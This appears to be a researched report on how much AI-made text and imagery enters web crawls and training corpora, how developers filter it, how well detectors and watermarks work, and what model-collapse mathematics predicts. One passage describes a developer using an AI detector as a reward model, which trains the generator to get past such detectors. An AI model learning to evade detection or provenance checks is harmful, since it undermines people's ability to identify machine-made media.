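None of these figures measures the share of all uploads that is AI-made. Kapwing reports that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. At the rate in the 2024 census, people post that many videos in about five days. Either AI-made videos are much rarer among all posts than in a new account's feed, or most of them have no label. Both are probably true to some extent. Kapwing acknowledged in its YouTube report that it could not tell whether the slop in its feed was due to YouTube's ranking or the number of such videos.

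### Channels that YouTube removed

On 21 January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting low-quality AI video a top priority for the year, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Kapwing then rechecked its list of the 100 slop channels with the most subscribers and found that 11 no longer existed and five were empty, Net Influencer reported. Those 16 channels had collected 4.7 billion views and 35 million subscribers. Tubefilter (2026) put the number of affected channels at 18 or more and said such videos were still common on the platform.

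Kapwing made these counts, not YouTube, and they don't show who removed a missing channel or why. The removed channels include some of the largest, such as one that posted crude videos about the cartoon *Dragon Ball* and had more than 1.2 billion views.

Removing a channel makes its original videos unavailable to anyone who collects data later, but it doesn't affect copies that developers have already downloaded or other users have reuploaded. At least four-fifths of the listed channels were not removed.

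### AI-written text in web crawls

Much more precise measurements exist for the text in web crawls, which can also carry a meme into a later model.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* has the largest sample, 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises when well-linked sites link to a site. They sampled each tier separately because a simple random sample would have included few pages from the most important sites, then weighted the results to match the archive as a whole.

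They used software that detects AI-written text, which makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a detector flags a share f of pages. If it wrongly flags a share e of human-written pages and catches a share s of AI-written ones, the true share p is

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

In the researchers' tests on English text, the main detector, Open Pangram, caught about 72% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written pages. If it flagged 20% of the pages in a crawl, correcting for both kinds of error would put the AI-written share at about 23%. The researchers made this correction with a more elaborate statistical model that uses separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the rate of wrong flags by running the detector on crawls from before 2022, when AI-written text was so rare that almost every flag had to be a mistake.

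Their model estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The figure includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised, so it is higher than the share written wholly or mainly by AI.

AI text was most common in the least-linked tier of the web, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It appeared on 27.5% of pages there, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked tier. Much of the web's local detail is on these small sites, so the finding is relevant to the worry that later models will lose that detail. It doesn't show that any detail has been lost, because a restaurant owner, for example, may have asked a model only to tidy the grammar.

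The AI share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The second figure is much less certain. In tests, the detector caught only 36% of AI-written text in languages other than English, and the test texts came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests didn't cover. The 17% is also an average across all non-English languages, so it doesn't measure the share in any single one, such as Indonesian or Romanian.

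The estimate depends heavily on one detector, Open Pangram. The team also ran Binoculars on pages containing English, but according to the team's model, Binoculars did little better than chance on real web pages.

### Why the estimates range from 10% to 35%

Other studies report figures that seem to conflict with the 24%. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. They found signs of AI writing on 10% of pages in July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew compares the second figure with one from Jonas Doležal and colleagues, who also found about 35%, but among English pages that were new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025.

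| Study | Pages counted | Corrected for detector errors? | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 crawl | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same crawl, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages, August 2026 crawl | Yes | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | The same crawl, only English pages | Yes | 32.8% |
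| Doležal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025 | No | 35% |

Page age explains most of the difference between 10% and 35%. A crawl contains many pages from before ChatGPT, and almost none of those can be AI-written. If a little over a quarter of the pages were newer than ChatGPT and 35% of those contained AI text, the overall share would be about 10%. This check is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages may not be typical.

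The same distinction explains how the AI-written share of a whole crawl can keep rising even if writers' use of AI stops growing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites studies by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI-written share of new English articles was fairly steady from early 2025 to early 2026, and was most recently nearly half. As new pages accumulate and old ones disappear, the share in the whole crawl moves towards the share among new pages.

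The 10% covers English pages without correction and the 24% covers all languages with correction, but these differences don't explain the gap. On English pages alone, the second estimate rises to 32.8%. Correcting the 10% for detector errors raises it only to about 13%, using the formula above with the 72% catch rate and the roughly 1% of older pages that Open Pangram flagged in the Pew sample. The detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI-written pages for the corrected figure to reach nearly 33%.

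The two teams seem to have used the detector differently. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English pages in one study and about 1% in the other. One team also extracted only the main text of each page and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, while Pew Research Center describes giving the detector the page's body text. This difference could affect the results, because AI text was about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. Neither study tested whether such choices account for the gap. The safest estimate is that between a tenth and a third of English pages contained AI text in the summer of 2026.

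Whichever figure is right, it covers only web pages that meet the 500-character minimum, which excludes most individual captions and comments. A fan's article about Tralalero Tralala would count, but not a one-line joke under the video. The figures are also shares of the raw crawl, before any developer has filtered it.

### The missing figure for images and video

None of these crawl studies measured images or video. Pew Research Center used text files from which Common Crawl had already removed images and other media, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* also analysed only text. They therefore do not show what share of the pictures a crawler can find are AI-made, which is the figure that matters most for image generators.

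The share of AI-written pages is a poor estimate of the share of AI-made images in web crawls. A shop may put an AI-written description next to an ordinary photograph of a Ballerina Cappuccina toy, and a journalist may illustrate a human-written article with an AI-made meme. The TikTok figures are a poor estimate too, because they describe what a search or ranking system selected on a platform that public crawls mostly miss.

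Researchers could adapt the method they use for text. They would draw a random sample of image links from a crawl, download the pictures and check each one, using pictures from before 2022 to see how often the check went wrong. Stanusch and colleagues found no automatic detector that could reliably handle the blurry and mixed images common on social media, but people could check a sample by hand. With 2,000 pictures, the sampling error would be about two percentage points at most. The larger problem would be that people can no longer recognise some AI-made pictures, so the measured share would be too low.

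## Developers' accounts: what enters the training data and what is removed

Nobody has published the share of AI-made pictures in a web crawl, but several developers have described how they handle such pictures when building a training corpus. The fullest accounts come from Chinese companies, most of which let anyone download the finished generator. Outsiders can't inspect the datasets, so they have to take these accounts largely on trust, though some include exact thresholds and reasons. Almost all the accounts concern still images.

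### Four ways in

Open collections and web pages still supply much of the raw material. In *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their team at Alibaba gathered billions of image–text pairs from public datasets, image-rich websites, search engines and shopping platforms. One of the datasets, LAION-5B, dates from 2022, when AI-made pictures were still rare online. Old collections like this need little filtering for AI-made images, but they lack later AI-made memes such as Tralalero Tralala.

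The Alibaba team also ranked more than 100 million entries from Wikidata, a public database of named things, by how well linked they were, and kept about three million names. It then searched the web for pictures of each. A meme character with a prominent enough entry could enter a corpus this way even if no general crawl had picked it up.

A company that owns a platform can train AI models on its users' posts. X's terms of service have allowed this since a revision in November 2024, and in June 2025 X barred outside developers from doing the same. Meta has said since 2023 that it trains generative models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photographs. In May 2025 it began using the public posts of adults in the European Union, who can object. Google confirmed in June 2025 that it trains its video generator Veo on some YouTube videos. TikTok's privacy policy has listed training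 machine-learning models as one of its uses of people's data, but this could refer only to its ranking system. Such terms permit a company to use posts but don't identify which clips it used.

Licensed stock libraries, which are supposed to be the cleanest source, can contain AI-made images. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's generator Firefly were AI-made, some of them with the rival generator Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-made work. Adobe had promoted Firefly as commercially safe because it was trained on licensed and public-domain images. Adobe replied that moderators check every submission for recognisable characters and logos, so few memes are likely to have come in by this route.

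Adobe has kept the same general description of Firefly's training data since then and doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. The description does not rule out AI-made stock images. Since April 2025, the Firefly app has also offered generators from other companies, including Google and OpenAI, so a picture "made in Firefly" may come from a model trained on quite different data.

The remaining way in is distillation.

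### Training on GPT-4o's pictures

*Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI-made images are worth training on, even though real ones are plentiful, because some pictures people ask for barely exist as photographs. The team used GPT-4o to make about 179,000 images, of which 38,000 were surreal. For these, GPT-4o took a common object, listed its usual properties and changed them, giving a white banana or a house built of bananas. Another 73,000 combined people, objects and scenes from several reference pictures. The other 68,000 followed detailed instructions about number, colour and position.

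The team then trained Bagel on this set for 24,000 steps. Bagel is an open model that had already learned from trillions of units of text and image data. The extra training made it better at following complex prompts and drawing fantastical scenes, and the same images also improved two other models. Other teams had taken the same approach earlier. BLIP3-o's developers used about 10,000 GPT-4o images, and another team improved Janus-Pro with a set called ShareGPT-4o-Image.

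The surreal images resemble Italian Brainrot, whose characters also combine everyday things in impossible ways. A later model that is good at drawing a crocodile crossed with a bomber may have learned the skill from a distillation set, without being trained on the meme itself.

GPT-4o's pictures were known for a warm, yellowish cast, so models trained on them are a good place to test whether a model picks up the look of its training images. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement. One of the tests that Ye and colleagues built checks objects, counts, colours, positions and sizes, but a picture with a faint yellow tint would probably pass it. The team noticed that GPT-4o places objects against clean, empty backgrounds without being asked, and valued the images partly for that reason. A model trained on them could easily learn to do the same, although this is an inference. A researcher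 could easily check for the yellow cast by giving Bagel the same prompts before and after the extra training and comparing the average colour of the results.

### LongCat-Image, step by step

The closest thing to documented inheritance from AI-made images is Meituan's complaint about texture in the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025). The report, from a Chinese company best known for food delivery, also has one of the most detailed accounts of a filtering pipeline. It covers a generator released in December 2025 and a dataset of 1.2 billion samples.

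The raw collection might include several copies of an AI-made picture of Ballerina Cappuccina, the dancer with a coffee cup for a head. The developers first remove exact duplicates by comparing file fingerprints, which match only if two files are identical. They then use a model called SigLIP to find near-duplicates. They don't say how much a variant has to differ to be kept.

The developers then filter by size, discarding any image whose shorter side is under 384 pixels or whose longer side is more than four times the shorter. This removes thumbnails and long comic strips.

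A detector then looks for visible watermarks. Some Brainrot videos still carried their generator's watermark, so such a filter would remove some AI-made memes without testing whether they were AI-made. It would miss memes if a user had cropped out the watermark.

The remaining images must score at least 4.5 on LAION-Aesthetics, an automatic rating of beauty. The developers say they chose this threshold to remove poor images while keeping enough variety. An audit of the rating found that it reflects the tastes of the people it learned from.

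The AI-content filter comes last. Meituan built its own detector for this and doesn't report how often it is wrong.

Models then assign each remaining image a category and a style, read any text in it, and try to identify celebrities, fictional characters and brands. Other models use this information to write captions at four levels of detail. During training, the generator gets the most detailed caption 65% of the time and just a list of things in the picture 5% of the time.

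The naming step determines whether the phrase "Ballerina Cappuccina" is kept. Two of the models Meituan used for captions, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, had been released by the end of January 2025, the month Italian Brainrot began. Their training data is very unlikely to have included the character, so the name would be lost unless another tool supplied it.

The developers also limit illustrations, cartoons, anime and other art that pass every filter to about 0.5% of the pretraining data, because they found that too much art early on teaches the model simplified shapes and makes the photographs it generates worse. That is roughly six million images in a corpus of 1.2 billion. They raise the share step by step to 2.5% in the next stage, which they call mid-training.

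That later increase adds little. Based on the training steps and batch sizes in the report, the model was trained on about 6.1 billion images in pretraining, counting repeats, and about 0.2 billion in mid-training. Art would therefore make up around 0.6% of the images used before the final stages. A cartoonish meme is unlikely to influence this model, whether or not a person drew it.

Other developers make very different choices. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) classes about 27% of that generator's data as "design", which covers posters, slides, app screens, paintings and digital art. The two categories don't match, so comparing the numbers overstates the gap, but a drawn meme would fit far more easily into Qwen-Image's corpus. Qwen's developers also keep some original website captions because they contain names, including those of cartoon characters, that a captioning model would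 miss.

### Why Meituan removes AI-made images, and when it adds them

Meituan's developers give two reasons for the filter. A small amount of AI-made material gave their model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. It also made training settle too early on a narrow solution, so the model improved faster at first but could not become as realistic later. The developers cite their own experiments but give no figures and do not name the generators that made the images. Their report is useful, and they have a reason to get the answer right, but it does not show how much AI-made material causes these problems.

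The developers' complaint is about the surface appearance of AI-made images, so one with a convincing photographic texture would presumably trouble them less. The complaint isn't evidence that they worry about a model learning memes or about culture becoming more uniform.

The report's introduction says that the team excludes all AI-made data from pretraining and mid-training, but a later passage describes adding AI-made images in mid-training. The team trained small add-on modules on a few examples each of rare subjects and styles, generated more images with them, and mixed in a small proportion. This was meant to strengthen the tail of the distribution, which model collapse is supposed to wear away. In fine-tuning, the team added more AI-made images, picked by hand. In practice, it seems to keep out generated images of unknown origin and use its own where they help.

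An AI-content detector also serves as one of the reward models that score the generator's pictures during the last stage of training. It favours pictures it classifies as photographs. This should reduce the plastic look, but it also trains the generator to get past a detector.

If people post those pictures online, filters built in a similar way will probably catch fewer of them. No study has tested this, and a developer can retrain a filter on newer images. Still, a detector's success with last year's generators does not reliably predict how well it will do with generators trained against a detector.

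### What other developers report

Tencent's team began with over 10 billion raw images and kept less than 45% of them, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). After adding some specialised collections, it had nearly five billion. The team argues that AI-made images distort the natural distribution of the data and make training less stable. It runs a detector on each image and drops all images from any source where it finds a high proportion of AI-made ones. *Symbiotic-MoE*, as noted earlier, describes a similar rule.

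Tencent's other filters, which detect large amounts of text, collages, prominent borders and logos, may affect memes just as much. A picture with a joke in block capitals above and below it, or a grid of four reaction shots, could easily fail one of these checks even if a person made it in 2012. The team later adds deliberately chosen collections of text-heavy and stylised images, so it doesn't exclude such formats entirely.

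Wang and colleagues at Alibaba described a similar filter in 2026. They trained a classifier and removed only the images it scored as most likely to be AI-made, on the grounds that hidden flaws in them could limit the new model's quality. They were also more tolerant of visible defects than Meituan was. They kept a controlled share of images with such defects and described the defects in the captions, so that the model would learn to recognise and avoid them. A blurry screenshot of a meme might therefore stay in the training data.

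Alibaba's team also uses generators. To teach a model to edit pictures, the team needs pairs of images from before and after a change, and for difficult tasks it has other generators make them. It then filters these pairs partly by how likely they are to look AI-made, favoring images that a detector would take for real ones.

One account for video comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform that also runs the video generator Kling. *LPM* (2025) describes a model that repairs blurry or badly compressed video. Its developers removed AI-made images from the training data because many of them have overly smooth surfaces and too little of the random fine detail found in photographs. The model restores video rather than generating it, so its data rules may not apply to Kling.

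Qwen's position is less clear. Its developers said that about 5% of the training data for the first Qwen-Image was synthetic, and that this consisted of text rendered onto images by ordinary software. They ruled out pictures from other AI models, citing visual flaws, garbled text and biases. But the filters they describe for the early stages don't include an AI detector, so it is unclear how they would have spotted AI-made pictures from the web. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists filters for broken files, duplicates, rotation, poor captions and several other problems, but none for AI-made images. The team may have such a filter and not have mentioned it.

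The developers of several of the best-known generators publish much less information. The HunyuanImage 3.0 developers complain that the leading systems are mostly closed, citing OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedream, among others. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a long survey of the field by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), titles its section on closed models "A Speculative Reading".

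Google has been more open in the past. Its 2024 paper on the generator Imagen 3 said that the team removed AI-made images to keep the model from learning their flaws and biases. OpenAI, Midjourney and xAI don't appear to have published a comparable account of how they treat AI-made pictures in pretraining. This gap is serious in xAI's case because its Grok Imagine is the largest source of clips in Coignion and colleagues' estimate, and the company also controls X, where many of those clips end up and whose terms allow training on them.

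### What a filter leaves behind

A filter that catches most AI-made images still leaves some. Let a be the AI-made share of the raw collection, c the share of AI-made images that the filter catches, and w the share of real images that it wrongly removes. The AI-made share of what remains is

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − w)]

Suppose 10% of the images are AI-made, and the filter catches 90% of these but wrongly removes 2% of the real ones. Out of every 1,000 images, 10 AI-made and 882 real ones remain, so the AI-made share falls from 10% to about 1.1%. In a corpus the size of LongCat-Image's, that share would still be about 13 million AI-made images, roughly twice the amount of art allotted to its pretraining. The filter also removes one real image for every five AI-made ones.

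The result depends heavily on the kind of image. If 10% of cartoons are AI-made and the filter catches only half of those, about 5.4% of the remaining cartoons will be AI-made. A developer who checked only the overall figure would not see how many AI-made cartoons remained.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 10% is a round number, and Meituan, Tencent and Alibaba give no error rates for their detectors. Independent tests of other detectors give some idea of realistic error rates.

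### Detectors on pictures from social media

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) notes that most tests of detectors have used tidy collections of synthetic images. Detectors do worse on pictures from social media, and their results vary widely.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven detectors on AI-made images they had found on X, Facebook and Reddit by searching for hashtags such as #aiart. The detectors caught between 7.5% and 55.5% of the images. The team had trained all eleven on images of only cars, cats, chairs and horses from two old generators, and had removed obvious fakes from the test by hand. A company that trains its detector on images from current generators should do much better.

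Detectors need to work on compressed images, because people repost memes again and again and platforms often compress them each time. When Li and colleagues saved their test images as heavily compressed JPEG files, eight of the eleven detectors caught fewer than 2% of the fakes on average.

Ali (2026) reports better results in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Ali tested detectors on 2,000 AI-made images that people posted on X in the first week after OpenAI released GPT-Image-2, and on 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Two open detectors caught 85% and 79% of the AI-made images, though the first also flagged 17% of the photographs. A third, Community Forensics, caught only 7.5%, mainly because its default cut-off was far too strict for these images. On a sample of 400, Hive's commercial detector caught 84%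 and flagged no photographs.

Combining methods helped. Ali ran five of them on the smaller sample and counted an image as AI-made only if at least two flagged it. This caught 91.5% of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged 2% of the photographs. These rates are almost exactly those in the worked example. The table applies several of these results to a collection that is 10% AI-made.

| Method | Tested by | AI-made images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | AI-made share left |
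|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of five methods agree | Ali | 91.5% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Hive | Ali | 84% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Community Forensics | Ali | 7.5% | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| SAFE | Li and colleagues | 16.4% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| CLIPDetection | Li and colleagues | 55.5% | 46.7% | 8.5% |

The last two rows show that a catch rate can be misleading. CLIPDetection catches over three times as many AI-made images as SAFE, but it also removes nearly half of the real ones, so AI-made images make up the same share of what remains with either detector.

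Real photographs are also an easy comparison. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by generating images from descriptions of real ones, so that both groups showed similar things. They used 42 generators, then put the pictures through random chains of blurring, recompression, colour changes and similar processing. They measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a random AI-made image than to a random real one, which would be 50% for guessing. On the hardest processed images, the best ready-made detector reached 55%, and the best detector retrained on the team's own data reached 75%.

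The processing hid fakes and also made detectors flag more real images as fake, and the researchers attribute much of the loss to these false positives. A filter may therefore remove a human-made meme because people have reposted it so often. The test contains few typical memes, however, because the team left out real images dominated by text, as well as collages and pictures with several panels.

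Cartoons are the biggest gap in detection. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that three detectors correctly classed between 97% and 99.5% of 1,000 human-made cartoons as not AI-made, but the researchers suggest that the detectors default to that answer for unfamiliar styles. If so, they would also miss AI-made cartoons. The assumption that a filter catches half of AI-made cartoon memes is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower.

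### Marks that disappear on upload

Developers would not need to guess which files are AI-made if every AI-made file carried a reliable provenance mark. One common type, C2PA, is a signed record of a file's origin, stored in the file's metadata. X strips metadata from images when people upload them, so Ali found no C2PA record in the GPT-Image-2 pictures. Anyone who collects images from X does not get this information, even when OpenAI attached it.

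A watermark in the pixels can survive posting. Ali checked 200 of the pictures for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI has adopted, and found it in 36, or 18%. The low share mostly reflects timing. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April 2026 had the watermark, while 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did, or about 65%. OpenAI seems to have started using it during that week, and some of the later posts may show pictures made earlier. Ali found SynthID in none of the 200 photographs.

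A dataset builder's main difficulty is access to the watermark detector. OpenAI let people check images on a website but offered no way to automate checks in bulk, and Ali needed about four days to check 400 images. OpenAI can presumably screen billions of files for its own watermark, but a rival can't. Nobody can use SynthID to find images from a generator that never added it.

### What filters remove by accident, and what they miss

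Dropping whole sources must remove human work too. If 6,000 of the 10,000 pictures on a fan site are AI-made and a developer blocks the site, the block also removes 4,000 human-made drawings and photographs. Tencent doesn't say what proportion triggers a block, or whether a "source" is a website, an account or a purchased collection. Stanusch and colleagues found that most AI-made videos in their TikTok searches came from accounts that posted nothing else, so blocking those accounts would remove little human work. But blocking a regional forum because its members have started posting AI-made greetings cards could remove the only pictures of a local festival. This is an inference, since no study has counted what such blocks remove.

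The distinction between AI-made and real footage is also becoming less clear. Kuaishou automatically runs its repair model on videos that account for about 45% of the platform's viewing time. The people and places in those videos are real, but a model has filled in some of the skin, leaves and fur. A strict detector might reject these videos, while a lenient one would let model-made texture into the corpus as ordinary footage. Again, nobody has published a test of this.

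An image filter doesn't remove text, so a fan's article about Ballerina Cappuccina can still influence an image generator indirectly, through the training data of the model that interprets prompts. In LongCat-Image that model is Qwen2.5-VL, and Meituan's filter did not apply to its training data. No study has traced a meme along this route, but a developer could remove every picture of the character and still end up with a system that encodes roughly what she looks like.

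## Mathematical models: when repeated training loses variety

Even a good filter leaves some AI-made pictures in the training data, so later generators learn partly from earlier ones. Researchers have worked out mathematically what happens if this continues for many generations of models. Their proofs cover the training step, and sometimes selection by users, but use no data from real platforms.

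### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest version replaces the generator with a bell curve that describes one property of pictures, such as brightness. The curve's centre is called the mean, and its width is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Training the first model means calculating the mean and variance of n real pictures. That model then produces n new pictures, the next model is trained on those alone, and so on.

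Each round loses a little variance because a sample's points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the fit divides the sum of squared distances by n, then on average

new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰). A few runs that keep much more variance pull this average up, and about half of all runs would end with less than 13%.

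Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead, which keeps the average variance constant across runs. But the variance still shrinks in most runs and grows very large in a few, and after 100 rounds half of the runs have less than about 36% of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually falls to zero if the loop continues. The model's pictures become more alike as the variance falls, and less like the originals because the mean also drifts.

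The same factor applies to motifs. Suppose every picture shows either a local motif or a generic one, and each model copies the proportions in its n training pictures exactly. If s is the local motif's share, the quantity s(1 − s) is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round, until only one motif is left. A local motif that starts at 10% has a 10% chance of taking over and a 90% chance of vanishing, even though nobody prefers either motif.

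For a large corpus, this effect is tiny, but rare items are still at risk. With a billion pictures, 100 rounds would remove about one ten-millionth of the variance. But if a motif appears once per sample on average, any given sample has a 37% chance of missing it, and a motif that drops out of a closed loop can't come back. Real generators also make mistakes that a larger sample doesn't fix, so they can lose more than the bell-curve model predicts.

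### When the old data stay

Shumailov and colleagues first circulated their argument in 2023, a year before it appeared in *Nature*. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that each generation's data replace the earlier data, because on the real web people add new pages to old ones. They trained a series of language models and confirmed that replacing the data led towards collapse, but found that keeping the earlier data avoided it.

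The bell curve shows why. Suppose each round adds n new pictures to the pool and the next model trains on everything. When the pool holds k batches, the fit multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(n × k²)

With n = 100, the first fit loses 1% of the variance, the second 0.25% and the third 0.11%. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total loss stays near 1.64% however long the loop runs. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, give the exact limit:

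final variance = original variance × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100, this is 98.4%. Even for n = 10, it is 84%, whereas replacing the data each round would leave less than 0.01% on average after 100 rounds. Most of the variance remains even though the share of real data in the pool falls towards zero.

Developers can't train on an endlessly growing pool, so Kazdan and colleagues also tried training on a fixed-size sample of it each round. Errors on real data rose faster than when models trained on the whole pool, but more slowly than when new data replaced old, and they usually levelled off. This held in five settings, from bell curves to small language models trained on children's stories.

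These tests measured the average fit to real data, which can hide the loss of a rare motif. If AI-made pictures without the motif double the size of the pool, the motif will appear half as often in a sample of fixed size, but the average error might hardly change.

### The dispute over real training data

Kazdan and colleagues consider collapse unlikely because people keep adding new material and developers filter what they collect. Developers' accounts partly support this view. Alibaba's team, for example, still uses a dataset from 2022. Kazdan's group also found that filtering is worthwhile. When they fine-tuned a language model on more than 1,024 real examples, adding AI-written ones almost always made it worse. With fewer real examples, a small amount of AI-written text helped.

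*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion, partly because it uses a stricter definition of collapse, based on whether additional data still improve a model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which summarises this research, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop the improvement.

The damage can still be small. Suppose someone estimates the average brightness of photographs, and one picture in every thousand is AI-made and ten units too bright. The estimate will be 0.01 units too high however many pictures they collect. Beyond a certain point, more data with the same flaw won't improve the estimate, but it will still be very good.

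Dohmatob and colleagues also find that synthetic data generally harm larger models more when the data differ clearly from real data. This pattern can reverse once a model is big enough to fit its training data exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of "collapse", which helps explain why researchers can disagree about it while accepting each other's calculations.

The most general reassuring result comes from Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*. In their setup, each round adds fresh real data and output from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything so far. They make three main assumptions:

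- The fresh data are independent samples from the same target distribution every round.
- On n clean samples, the training method's error falls at least as fast as n^(−p), for some positive number p.
- The error of a mixture is never larger than the weighted average of its parts' errors.

If α is the real share of each round's additions, they prove that the error after t rounds is at most proportional to

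t^(−min(p, α))

with an extra factor of log t when p and α are equal. The error therefore goes to zero for any α above zero, but it may do so extremely slowly. Take p = 0.5. If 60% of each round's additions are real, the bound halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. If only 10% are real, halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds. The team's simulations broadly matched the predicted speeds.

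In a more encouraging practical test, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model for 50 rounds. The model kept most of its variety when each round included 10% real text, but lost nearly all of it without any real text.

Wang, Niu and Li also prove that if the real data are always biased in the same way, the models converge to the biased version. For example, if the real data always include too few pictures of a region, the models will keep producing too few. In this setup, repeated training neither corrects the shortage nor makes it worse in the long run.

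The paper acknowledges that its proof doesn't directly cover the likelihood-based objectives many generators use and that it leaves out selection by users and platforms.

### When users choose what survives

Selection can destroy variety even with unlimited data and perfect training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offered four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarged their favourite, and a dataset called JourneyDB collected the enlarged pictures.

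In their model, users see K candidates. Each picture x has a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it, and they choose it with probability

e^r(x) / (the sum of e^r over the K candidates)

The next generator trains on the chosen pictures. When K is large, this gives

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all the model's output)

Pictures that users like more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. A small number of candidates (K) limits the speed of this change, since with four candidates a picture's share can at most quadruple in one round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if training uses only chosen output, the average reward keeps rising until the model makes only the most-liked kinds of picture in its original range.

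This resembles what happens to a meme, though a platform adds its own ranking and people choose more than once. It also resembles training with reward models.

### A local motif over five rounds

Suppose a local motif appears in 10% of a model's pictures and a generic one in the other 90%, so the odds are 1 to 9. Users prefer the generic motif strongly enough to double its odds each round. If each new model trains only on the pictures users select, the odds after five rounds are 1 to 288 (9 × 2⁵), and the local motif's share has fallen to about 0.35%.

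Now suppose half of each round's training data is fresh human work in which the motif still has 10%. Let L be its share of the current model's output. Selection doubles the weight of the generic pictures, so the local share of the selected pictures is

L / (L + 2(1 − L)) = L / (2 − L)

The next model learns from equal parts of fresh and selected pictures:

next L = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × L / (2 − L)

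Starting from L = 0.10, the first round gives 0.05 + 0.026, or 7.6%. The share stops changing when next L equals L, which gives

2L² − 3.1L + 0.2 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.067, so the motif settles near 6.7%.

The table also includes a case with no fresh data, in which the developer keeps all the old data. The pool starts with one batch of real pictures, each round adds an equally large batch of selected output, and the model trains on the whole pool.

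| Round | Selected output only | Half fresh data | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 6.7% | about 1.2% |

Keeping old data prevents most of the loss of variety caused by sampling, but it only slows the loss caused by selection. Local motifs could therefore still fade even if everything Kazdan and colleagues found about accumulation is correct.

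The level at which the motif settles depends heavily on the amount of fresh data. With 10% fresh data instead of half, it settles at about 1.8%, and with 90% it settles at 9.5%. The strength of selection also matters. If users' preference raised the generic motif's odds by only 15% a round, it would take five rounds to raise them as much as doubling does in one. Nobody seems to have measured the strength of selection for any real motif.

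A developer can also compensate by including more local pictures in the fresh data. To hold the motif at 10% when half the data is fresh, the fresh half would have to contain about 14.7% local pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm that looks for the cheapest mix of real data that keeps chosen categories above a minimum share. However, the developer has to know which categories to protect, so the algorithm would not help preserve local detail that nobody has listed.

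### Groups with different tastes

Disagreement among users doesn't automatically protect variety. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies users whose ratings vary at random around a common score. When a model is repeatedly trained without real data, the picture with the highest average score still comes to dominate its output.

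The result can also depend on tiny differences in popularity. If the local motif were 1% more popular than the generic one, it would become the majority after about 220 rounds, but it would vanish if it were 1% less popular.

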